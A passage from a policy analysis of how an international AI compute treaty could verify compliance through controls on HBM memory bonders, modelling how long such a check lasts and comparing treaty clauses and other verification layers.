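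This pattern partly supports the argument that controls speed copying. Chinese firms gained market share in etching, where controls had restricted foreign tools, and lost share in bonding, where buyers could still get them. But their share barely moved in lithography, which was also restricted, so the difficulty of copying a tool matters at least as much as protection from foreign competition. The fall in bonding may also reflect the HBM boom outside China, which increased sales of Korean bonders and could have reduced Chinese firms' share even if their sales grew.

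These data show that Chinese factories increasingly accept domestic machines, but they could not rule out a secret bonder. CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and leaves out tools that a company builds for its own use. The data also cannot show how many months the controls took off the replication time, because we cannot observe how China would have progressed without them.

### Assured supply

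A memory maker would copy bonders to produce memory for sale, including memory for chips that the treaty allows. A government planning to cheat would want bonders that inspectors do not know about. A treaty that banned bonder sales would strengthen the commercial motive, while one that guaranteed access to monitored bonders would weaken it. Neither would have much effect on a government that had already decided to cheat.

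Reducing the commercial motive would still help. Without a domestic bonder industry, a secret programme would have fewer trained engineers, fewer parts suppliers and no ordinary business to use as cover. If a state could already buy as many bonders as it needed for declared production, inspectors who found it developing its own could reasonably ask why.

Nuclear policy uses the same reasoning, since a state with assured fuel has less need for its own centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states to buy if their normal supply fails for exceptional reasons. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium, but it had no enrichment industry to give up. Iran bought into the European enrichment company Eurodif in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it, and has since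 cited this as a reason to enrich its own.

Unlike reactor fuel, bonders last, so a state could accept 50 monitored machines, expel the inspectors and keep stacking memory for as long as its spare parts held out. It could also let its engineers study the machines, which would shorten the replication time that the offer was meant to lengthen. Supplying finished HBM instead would be closer to supplying fuel, since each stack goes into one accelerator and the state would need more stacks to build more accelerators. But the state would then depend on every delivery, and CXMT would lose business it has spent years building.

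If a treaty did supply machines, regular servicing by the manufacturer would help inspectors. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers already argue that if they withdrew their technicians from China, Chinese engineers would take over the work and reduce dependence on foreign firms sooner. The toolmakers have an interest in this argument because they earn money from servicing. They also point out, more usefully for verification, that technicians can see how a factory is using its machines. A technician who visits a bonder twice a year can confirm that it is still there and read how many dies it has placed.

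### Would a state trust the offer?

The closest recent test is discouraging. When the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, the Chinese government urged companies not to buy American chips unless they had to. It also reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS. China preferred to protect its own industry even though it was short of good AI processors.

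A treaty could bind several supplier countries, whereas Washington could withdraw permission to sell the H200 at any time. But after the new American chip restrictions of November 2026, China has good reason to doubt any promise of access.

MIRI's draft agreement would make the problem worse, because China would need American consent for each new bonder. Under a credible offer, replacement machines and parts for declared factories would instead be approved automatically unless the treaty's technical body found a violation, and suppliers in more than one country would have to honour it. Inspectors could also keep several years of spare parts under seal inside the buyer's country. That would reassure the buyer, but a buyer that left the treaty could easily seize the parts.

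Even a well-designed offer would probably not persuade China to stop developing its own tools. Naura already has a bonder to sell, the rule on domestic equipment guarantees it a market, and YMTC is aiming for 70% domestic tools, although it still depends on foreign ones for its most advanced memory (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). The offer has a better chance with countries that want AI chips but have no toolmakers, because they would give up little by accepting it. Their replication times are also longer already.

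### The shift to hybrid bonding

Memory makers are preparing to replace the thermocompression bonder, the machine a secret programme would most likely copy. *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) reports that SK Hynix was evaluating a hybrid bonder from Hanwha Semitech on one of its production lines in July 2026. Hybrid bonding makes stacks thinner, so more dies fit into the same height.

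This is a setback for a commercial rival, because a Chinese company that matched a 2024 thermocompression bonder might find that the best customers had already switched to newer tools.

Such a lead adds almost nothing to treaty verification. A secret programme could keep making the eight-die memory stacks used in the H100 and pair them with logic dies designed for that memory. Its accelerators would be slower than the newest ones, but a treaty limit on training is measured in operations, so a training run of 10^24 operations would break MIRI's limit whichever chips it used.

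Old chips may become more dangerous over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that improvement at about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a cheater would need only one twenty-seventh of the operations to reach the same capability. A training run that takes 1,000 H100s for a month today would then take about 37. Each accelerator made with a copied bonder would bring the cheater closer to a capability the treaty was meant to prevent, even if the bonder itself had not improved.

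A technical lead would help verification only if old memory stopped being usable. This could happen if no available logic die worked with it, but a state able to make its own logic dies could make ones that do.

The shift also creates new work for inspectors. As memory makers replace their thermocompression bonders, the old machines may reach the second-hand market, where China's EUV project reportedly found many of its components. Inspectors would need records showing who bought each machine or that it was scrapped. They would also need to track hybrid bonders, which have uses outside HBM. YMTC, for example, already uses hybrid bonding to join whole wafers for flash memory. Its experience does not transfer directly to stacking individual dies, but it gives China a better starting point than it had with thermocompression.

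### What AI-assisted engineering could speed up

The estimate of three to seven years comes mostly from projects that began before AI systems could do much engineering. No one appears to have measured how much these systems shorten the development of chip-making tools. In the informed opinion of American Affairs, AI design tools and data analysis may help Chinese engineers learn some of ASML's lessons about EUV faster, but they cannot replace experience in a working factory.

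The same division probably applies to bonders. Much of the early work happens on computers. Engineers write the software that finds each die in a camera image and corrects its position, simulate how heat spreads through the bonding head, and design the moving parts. AI can help with all of this, but it cannot speed up the delivery of machined parts or shorten a 1,000-hour endurance test, which takes six weeks.

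AI could still shorten physical testing somewhat by reducing the number of trials needed. At the 300 dies an hour in the base case, a trial of 400 eight-die stacks takes about 11 hours. Engineers spend far more time between trials working out what went wrong, ordering new parts and rebuilding the machine. Suppose a project needs eight such rounds of three months each, or two years in all. If better simulation let the team skip three of them, it would save nine months.

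The benefit from faster design alone depends on how long design takes. No published breakdown of project time exists for bonders, so the table shows three possibilities for a project that would otherwise take five years.

| Years spent on design and software | Total if AI halves that stage | Total if AI removes it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 4.25 years | 3.5 years |
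| 3 | 3.5 years | 2 years |

A stage of about 18 months seems plausible for a team that can take a commercial bonder apart, since it would be adapting a known design. Halving that stage would cut the total replication time by 15%, to four years and three months. This reduction matters more in the early years, when a treaty would rely most on the check. If every replication time in the 50% version of the survival curve were 15% shorter, the chance of a copy within two years would rise from 9% to 14%, and within three years from 25% to 34%.

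## How much weight a treaty can put on a check that lasts three to seven years

Treaty designers can decide in advance how much the treaty should depend on there being no working copy of the bonder, and when that dependence should end, even though they cannot know in which year the first copy will work. For this they need the probability that the first copy will work in each year, and an estimate of what the other verification layers would catch on their own.

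### From a range to a schedule

Suppose forecasters see a 10% chance that a state copies the bonder by year 3 and a 90% chance by year 7. If the possible dates follow a normal distribution, the chance that no copy exists is 74% at year 4, 50% at year 5 and 26% at year 6. The earlier survival curves instead assumed that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, which gives 66% at year 4 and 40% at year 5 for the same 10% and 90% points.

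Now add the other layers, such as data centre inspections and intelligence gathering. Suppose that together they catch 60% of violations, and that the tool-based check catches 80% for as long as it works. Both numbers are invented, since no AI treaty has a record to draw on. If the layers succeed or fail independently, a violation escapes all of them with probability 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Once the state has a working copy, the tool-based check catches nothing and 40% of violations escape. If S is the chance that no copy exists yet, then

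share of violations missed = 0.4 × (1 − 0.8 × S).

The table shows the results of this formula for the bell curve above and for the earlier, wider curve, in which three to seven years is a 50% range.

| Year of the copying effort | No copy yet (80% range) | Violations missed | No copy yet (50% range) | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| 2 | 97% | 9% | 91% | 11% |
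| 3 | 90% | 11% | 75% | 16% |
| 4 | 74% | 16% | 59% | 21% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 44% | 26% |
| 6 | 26% | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| 8 | 3% | 39% | 19% | 34% |

The miss rate triples by year 5 on either curve. The wider range gives a higher miss rate until then, because it allows for more fast programmes, and a lower one afterwards, because it also allows for more slow programmes.

The formula can also give a deadline. If the parties will tolerate missing at most one violation in five, S must be at least 62.5%. S falls below that after four and a half years on the bell curve, and after three years and nine months on the wider curve. If AI-assisted engineering shortened every replication time by 15%, the wider curve's deadline would fall to about three years and two months. By the deadline, the other layers must be able to catch 80% of violations without bonder records.

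For China the deadline comes much sooner, because it has already started developing its own tools. Suppose a treaty entered into force in December 2026, two years after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, and assume again a 20% chance that Naura's bonder is already good enough. Inspectors would then miss 14% of violations on the first day. The miss rate would pass the one-in-five limit after 15 months on the wider curve and after just under two years on the bell curve.

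### When the layers fail together

Independence is a generous assumption. A state that hides its bonders well probably also hides its data centres well.

Suppose half of all cheaters are careless and half are careful. The other layers catch 90% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones, which still averages 60%. The tool-based check catches 95% and 65%, which still averages 80%. Careless cheaters almost never escape both, but careful ones do so with probability 0.7 × 0.35, or about 25%. The overall miss rate at the start is therefore 13%, instead of the 8% obtained by multiplying the two average miss rates.

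A second kind of correlation appears later, because a state that has secretly built a bonder has shown that it can run a large project without leaks and has trained people to do so. Suppose the other layers catch only 40% of such a state's violations.

| Year of the copying effort | Layers independent | Careful and careless cheaters | Copying state also evades the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
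| 0 | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | 24% | 26% | 34% |
| 8 | 39% | 39% | 59% |

All three columns use the bell curve. The difference between careful and careless cheaters matters most while the tool-based check still works, and it disappears by year 8. The second kind of correlation matters most at the end, when it causes the treaty to miss more than half of all violations. Parties can reduce this correlation by choosing layers that rely on a cheater making different mistakes. An informant inside a memory plant and a power meter at a data centre have little in common, but two layers that depend on the same customs records could fail for the same reason.

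In year 5, an inspector using the bell curve calculates an average miss rate of 24%, but the state knows whether its own bonder works. Its chance of escaping detection is 8% without a working copy and 40% with one. A patient government would wait for a working copy before cheating, so the 8% would never apply to it. Against such a government, the survival curve measures how long the tool-based check delays cheating, and the other layers have to provide all the deterrence afterwards. The check is most useful against a government that wants its chips soon or one whose engineers never manage to copy the bonder.

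### Agreeing to something that will change

States have often signed agreements without knowing who would benefit most. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this problem formally. In the model, the parties are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and find out through experience. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they should want a limited term with a chance to renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when there is a lot of noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, because the parties then learn little about how the agreement is working.

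Koremenos tests the model on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and finds that the treaty's parties faced this kind of uncertainty and chose the solution the model predicts. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years and provided for a review every five years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

By this reasoning, an AI treaty should have a short first term because replication time is so uncertain. But the model assumes the parties learn at the same time. With bonders, a state knows when its own machine passes a factory test, while its partners may not find out until years later. Public evidence is also unreliable, given the record of exaggerated announcements and secret prototypes in Chinese chipmaking. Inspections of toolmakers would therefore help to detect copying and give the parties enough shared knowledge to make a renegotiation worthwhile.

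A party can also leave an agreement because of what it learns. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one party, where nobody knows at the start which party that is and anyone can leave at any time. In the model, a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other side. A government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its rival had a secret bonder would be in that position. To stay, it would need a remedy within the treaty that it preferred to leaving.

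### Expiry, review, trigger or automatic tightening

The simplest remedy is a fixed expiry date, which requires no proof that anyone has copied anything. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the parties could extend once by up to five years. They extended it, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. But if the whole treaty expires, the parties also lose the verification layers that still work. It would be better to end only the reliance on bonder records, and to do so early. If that reliance ended in year 5, the chance that the check had already failed would be more than 50% on the wider curve and 50% on the bell curve.

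AI proposals usually rely on scheduled reviews. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) calls for a review conference at least once a year. MIRI's draft, in the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, schedules one for three years after entry into force (*Article XIV*). If a state began copying on the day of signature, its chance of having a working copy by then is 10% on the bell curve and 25% on the wider one. For China, counting from December 2024 and allowing for Naura, the chance would be about 60%.

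A review may not lead to a change in the treaty, because a single government can block one. Under the same article, an amendment to the main text needs the support of a third of the parties before they formally consider it, and then every party must accept it. A change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A government with something to hide has the most reason to object to new inspections of toolmakers. The rule is understandable, since few states would sign a treaty that others could rewrite, but it means that the treaty has to include any response to copying from the start.

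Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would rely less on conferences. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he compared the necessary cooperation to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact about operations even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. Hundreds of officials on each side would deal with problems as they arose. They could discuss suspicions sooner, but this would not help officials who suspected nothing.

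A third option is to begin a review when evidence of copying appears, but that evidence may come late. If news of a working copy takes one year to get out, roughly as long as it took for China's EUV prototype, and inspectors have heard nothing by year 5, there is still a 24% to 32% chance that a copy exists. One year is probably optimistic, since delays in the centrifuge record ranged from 6 to 34 years.

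Someone must also decide what counts as evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's latest proposal, points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. It asks readers to imagine relying instead on the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A treaty trigger would also lack a clear signal if it depended on experts judging a bonder's yield from fragments of information.

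Events that are easier to observe would make better triggers, such as a toolmaker turning inspectors away, a recorded bonder disappearing, or a company announcing that customers were adopting its machine. Naura's half-year report would already have met the last condition. *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft offers another legal basis, because it lists advances in making AI chips or their components among the research that the treaty body must control or ban. Under the current wording, a government could argue that reproducing a ten-year-old machine is not an advance. If the drafters stated that copying an existing tool counts, a secret bonder project would violate the treaty long before the machine worked.

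Under the fourth option, stricter measures start automatically on a set date unless inspectors certify that they have examined the state's toolmakers and found no undeclared machines. These measures might include counting individual wafers at memory plants, lowering the cap on new AI chips, and making more unannounced inspections. The date would be based on the survival curve, and in the worked example it would be no later than three years and nine months after a new effort could have begun.

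| Clause | What sets it off | Useful against secret copying? | Can the copying state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date | Yes, if early enough | No |
| Scheduled review | A date, followed by a vote | Only if parties will act without proof | Yes, under MIRI's amendment rule |
| Evidence trigger | A reported event | Poor, because evidence comes late | Partly, by hiding or disputing evidence |
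| Automatic tightening | A date, unless inspectors certify | Yes | Only by leaving |

Automatic tightening handles secrecy best because it puts the burden of proof on the state that might be copying. But an honest state with no bonder programme would face tougher rules simply because time had passed. It could avoid them through certification, though it would have to let foreigners into its toolmakers' workshops. A sensible treaty would combine automatic tightening with an evidence trigger, which could tighten the rules earlier if a copy were discovered, and would use scheduled reviews to adjust the dates as forecasts improved.

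### What happened to the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used most of these devices and openly planned for a control on machines to weaken. Its negotiators used breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. This was two or three months before the deal. The agreement aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond.

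The limits ended at different times:

- For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges.
- For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.
- For 20 years, inspectors would monitor the workshops that made rotors and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts.
- For 25 years, they would track uranium ore concentrate.

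Monitoring of centrifuge production was therefore due to last twice as long as the main limit on the centrifuges themselves. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement and keep inspectors in the toolmakers' factories well after it had stopped relying on sales records. It could not easily copy Iran's one-year breakout time, which was long because each centrifuge did so little. One bonder is enough for a small violation. With one bonder from the base case and a store of finished dies, a state could stack memory for 1,000 accelerators in about three and a half weeks. Packaging and assembly take about eight weeks at the commercial pace, and a training run past 10^24 operations would take 29 days, for a total of about 16 weeks.

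The deal also had a clause that MIRI's amendment rule lacks, known as snapback, which could restore sanctions automatically. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but the veto would bring the sanctions back, so Iran's friends on the Council could not use one to protect it.

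None of the main limits lasted until its expiry date. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and gave the expiry dates as one reason. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the deal barely lasted two years. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore the sanctions, over Russian and Chinese objections.

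The Iran nuclear deal's openly scheduled expiry dates gave opponents an argument against the whole agreement, even though the first major limit still had years to run. Bonder rules that tighten over time would be easier to defend against that argument in Washington, though perhaps harder to defend in Beijing. Iran ended the extra monitoring of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made, so inspectors could not simply resume counting where they had left off. A gap of a few months in monitoring bonder factories would do similar damage, since a programme needs only one or two machines.

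### Why MIRI restricts tools more tightly than chips

A party can also defeat the treaty by leaving it. MIRI warns on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that a state could build a chip supply chain as a member and then withdraw, so its draft treaty restricts chip-making machines more tightly than chips.

Suppose one state leaves the treaty with 150,000 accelerators and another leaves with ten bonders like those in the base case. If accelerators last five years, the first state has almost none left by the end of that period. The second, if it has enough dies, has made 750,000 by then and is still producing.

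The argument for withholding tools is strongest for a state that could not otherwise get them soon. Withholding ten bonders from a state that will build its own in three years prevents three years of output, or 450,000 accelerators in the base case. That gain is large but temporary, and it has to be weighed against the case for assured supply. For China, with a median of two to three years left, the restriction adds little delay and gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The delay could be much longer for a country with chip plants but no toolmakers.

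MIRI also treats permission to make chips as a benefit of membership. States outside the treaty would get neither chips nor equipment, while members could build and own both without provoking a response from the others. If production couldn't be monitored, MIRI would fall back on banning the manufacture of any new AI chips. States would then lose the benefits of new chips for permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to visit factories. But the ban would simplify the tool-based check, because most high-bandwidth memory goes into AI accelerators, so a working production line for it would itself be suspicious.

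Rodriguez and Cox quote a different answer to withdrawal from Kokotajlo, a principle of reversibility under which the parties would destroy data centres built after the deal if it broke down. Otherwise a new race would begin with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. For bonders, this would mean destroying the machines delivered under the treaty. That could restore the earlier number of machines, but engineers who had spent five years running foreign bonders would still know how they worked.

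When the AI Futures Project discussed its plan with readers, one reader proposed going further and dismantling the whole supply chain, including fabs, EUV machines and the teams that build them. The reader guessed that if the treaty broke down, rebuilding all this and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years. That is plausible for lithography, and a three-to-seven-year wait for bonders would fall within that time. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be as good as the project's own plan, but raised the problem that a hidden stock of 100,000 processors, which gives little advantage when there are many monitored data centres, could give a large one if those centres had been destroyed. A single undetected bonder therefore matters more under a treaty that leaves fewer chips in open use.

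### Plan A's ten years

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends, but does not predict, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Both countries would locate existing chips, put auditors in chip factories and send all new chips to data centres that the other side could inspect.

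*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, distinguishes the plan's horizon of about ten years from the point at which AI training becomes impossible to track. Diplomatic agreements tend to collapse, so the parties should finish what they need to do within a decade or two. It also estimates that only 98.5% of existing chips would be found, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Verification would become hopeless once ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous AI, which is a few decades away.

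The last estimate, of a few decades, depends on how much computing power training needs. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's calculation that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organize in secret. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same capability would need only 0.2 to 0.4% after three years. The plan therefore includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and the estimate depends on those measures working.

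The ten-year estimate for a secret project depends more directly on chip-making tools. According to the AI Futures Project's discussion with readers, in the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, and reaches superintelligence around 2044. The AI Futures Project attributes the slow pace to the shortage of computing power. If the project has only the chips it hid at the beginning, its position gets worse every year, and one reader noted that most of those chips might fail after about five years of use.

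Copied bonders would change this. In the base case, ten bonders would add 150,000 accelerators a year, enough to match the original hidden stock in a little over three years. Even if every chip failed after five years, the project could keep 750,000 running indefinitely. So if Plan A's estimate counts only diverted chips, it assumes that inspectors can rule out secret production for the whole decade. The survival curves for a new effort give at most an 11% chance that bonder records could still support that assumption in year 10. Plan A's auditors would need another way to watch for new production well before then.

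Plan A's authors consider political failure a greater danger than a secret project. In a reply reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they estimate a chance of around 10% that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a chance of around 50% that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then. Spread evenly over ten years, that 50% is a risk of about 7% a year. A treaty with that risk, signed on the day a copying effort began, would have about a 70% chance of outliving the tool-based check. Even a fragile treaty will therefore probably last long enough to need a replacement for that check.

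### Is a short-lived check worth negotiating?

A sceptic could say that governments should not use scarce negotiating time on a check expected to last about five years. Access to suppliers' records, inspections of memory plants and rules for missing machines would all take long arguments to settle, and copying of the tools would then undo much of the result. Worse, the check might do harm after it failed. In the worked example, an inspectorate that still treated it as sound in year 5 would report a miss rate of 8% when the true rate was 24 to 26%. By year 8 the true rate would be four or five times the reported one. Other governments might cut their intelligence budgets or accept looser limits because of those reports.

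The claim that the effort would be wasted is the weaker part of this objection. Over the first five years of a new copying effort, inspectors in the example would miss an average of 12 to 15% of violations with the check and 40% without it. Those are also the years when a treaty has the fewest alternatives to the check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, concludes that inspectors could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. If that took three years, there would be a 75 to 90% chance that a new copying effort had not yet succeeded when the new verification system was ready.

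The early years also matter for the first count of chips, which will be hard even without secret production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The gap between those figures is 1.3 million, or nearly nine years of output from ten base-case bonders. At the start of a treaty, the uncertainty about old chips would far exceed what a small secret plant could add. While inspectors can still rule out home-made bonders, every chip they find reduces a fixed number of uncounted chips, but if secret production has begun, they can never be sure that number is shrinking.

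Some of the verification work would also remain useful after a state had copied the tools. Records of how many bonders foreign firms sold, and how many of those inspectors have located, would stay correct whatever domestic toolmakers did. Inspectors could still use them to estimate the most a state could make with imported machines, and could concentrate on the domestic ones. Without those records, they would have to search for both.

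The more serious objection is that the check could create false confidence, which depends on what inspectors report. If they report only that secret output is below some ceiling, readers may forget that the ceiling assumes no copy of the tools exists. Inspectors could instead publish the ceiling with the current probability that no copy exists, and stop publishing a ceiling when that probability fell below the agreed minimum. Officials might still quote the ceiling alone. The automatic clause protects against that better than careful wording does, because the stricter measures would begin on schedule even if officials overlooked the assumption.

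Delay also weakens the case for the check. Scher and colleagues warn that supply chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. If a treaty took effect at the end of 2029 and no new evidence had appeared, the chance that China still had no usable bonder would be about 40%. Inspectors relying on the layers in the example would initially miss about 27% of violations, more than three times the rate for a state that had not begun to copy the tools.

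## Moving verification to other layers before the tool-based check fails

In the worked example, a treaty that tolerated missing one violation in five had about four years before its other layers would have to catch 80% of violations without bonder records. Most of those layers do not exist yet. Some could start working within a year, while others depend on research that has barely begun.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the fullest set of lead times, which it describes as quick, low-confidence estimates. They are best read as minimums, because they assume that governments everywhere would act as urgently as the United States did after the September 11 attacks, and they cover design and installation but not the negotiations beforehand.

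### Declared factories and the dies inside them

Inspectors in a declared chip plant, with cameras and the right to interview staff, can see its production capacity and where its output goes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the lead time for this at less than a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by readiness and judged physical inspection to be deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot cover everything continuously.

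Domestic toolmaking weakens inspection because a country could install its own bonders in a building missing from the list of declared sites, where inspectors would never see them. A domestically made bonder in a declared plant would matter little, because inspectors would count its output with the rest. Adding toolmakers to the list would help. So would visiting plants during construction to confirm that they have no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Ten bonders need only about 45 square metres, so inspectors should check a packaging plant's floor plan as well as its machines.

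The closest substitute for bonder records is an account of the dies themselves. Inspectors would record the wafers entering each fab, the good dies leaving it and the scrap, then check that the good dies reached declared packaging plants. This would still work if a state copied the bonder, because every accelerator needs memory and logic dies. Dies from an undeclared fab would escape the account, but to equip such a fab without imports, a state would need to make its own lithography machines and many other tools.

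It is difficult to measure yield precisely enough to detect diversion. Suppose a plant processes 100,000 wafers a year for high-bandwidth memory, with 500 usable dies on each, or 50 million dies in all. If it reported 1% of its good dies as scrap, it could divert 500,000 dies, enough for 5,000 accelerators in the base case, where 40% of stacks are good. To detect the diversion of enough memory for 1,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to measure the plant's yield to within 0.2%. They could get closer to that precision by taking custody of rejected dies, testing a sample to confirm that they were faulty, and watching the rest being destroyed.

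*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows one to three years for tracking materials and components through the supply chain, and leaves the details to future work. As of 2026, die accounting is still only a proposal. It would also miss any dies that a state stored before the treaty and left out of its first declaration.

### A registry of chips

A registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location, and owners would update it at each sale. The lead time is again less than a year. Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no new science.

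Existing records are a poor starting point for verification. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that American export files show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many it still has. Only a special class of approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Inspectors also have to check that the listed chips are really there. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they filled the racks with non-working replica servers, attached copied labels and serial numbers, and had one of the men pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm who their hosts are, examine the labels for tampering and test that the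 equipment runs. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, because owners could not return chips that were already abroad.

Chips could help prove their own location. A trusted server sends a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

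Estimates of the lead time differ because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald, who are mainly concerned with smugglers, think regulators could introduce the method in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years, because a government with a good laboratory might extract the key from a chip and use it to answer from somewhere else. Major powers negotiating a treaty should plan on the longer figure.

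Once a state can make bonders, it may be able to stack chips in secret and leave them out of its registry. Testing the listed chips would not reveal the missing ones, even if every entry were accurate.

### Devices on or beside the chips

The layers so far establish where chips are, but a treaty that lets states keep using chips also has to check what the chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers that could eventually do this. It defines a layer strictly, as a set of similar methods that could verify the whole agreement without the others. Each layer has to confirm that declared work was done as described and obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no other work, and that no undeclared clusters exist.

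| Layer | How it works | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of its own work | Designs that resist a state with the chip in its hands; probably new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Suitable taps, and a way to spot undeclared work in the samples |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Reliable conversion of power into operations; tests for faked records |
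| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Evidence of how well they work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Evidence of how well they work |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A way for other countries to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The last three, the human layers, could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues list no research problems for the human layers, partly because their work is unclassified, so these layers may have weaknesses that the researchers could not discuss.

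The technical layers have long lead times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years for sensors, and two to five for a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor to monitor it. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, then four more years until enough of them are in use. That total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the tool-based check is likely to last. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise rates rules on data centre computing as verifiable after five years of serious effort.

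More funding could shorten some of this work, and little has been spent. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for the enclosure approach in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related devices in 2025. They estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

In the meantime, governments would need something simpler, such as dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links outside. The slow links can carry the text that users exchange with a model, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could verify this setup by using cameras and checking the cabling, without seeing any code. This approach suits loose limits better than strict ones, because a pod of 128 H100s would pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations in about seven and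 a half months without any outside link. As a last resort, inspectors can have the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

Copied bonders don't affect any of these devices in a declared data centre, but they do undermine the fourth task, ruling out undeclared clusters. The technical layers would do this by tracking every chip from the factory, or by building chips and servers that can't run without permission. Both methods depend on controlling production, and a state stacking memory in secret would leave the devices out. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips work only after inspectors have found the fabs. The technical layers therefore depend on the tool-based check more than they appear to, and once that check fails, the search for hidden clusters has to rely on satellites and people.

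### Searching for hidden data centres

A state planning to violate a treaty will exploit the enforcement task that inspectors do worst. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Inspectors can watch a known chip equally well in a large or small cluster, but a smaller hidden cluster is harder to find because it uses less power, employs fewer people and resembles more of the buildings around it.

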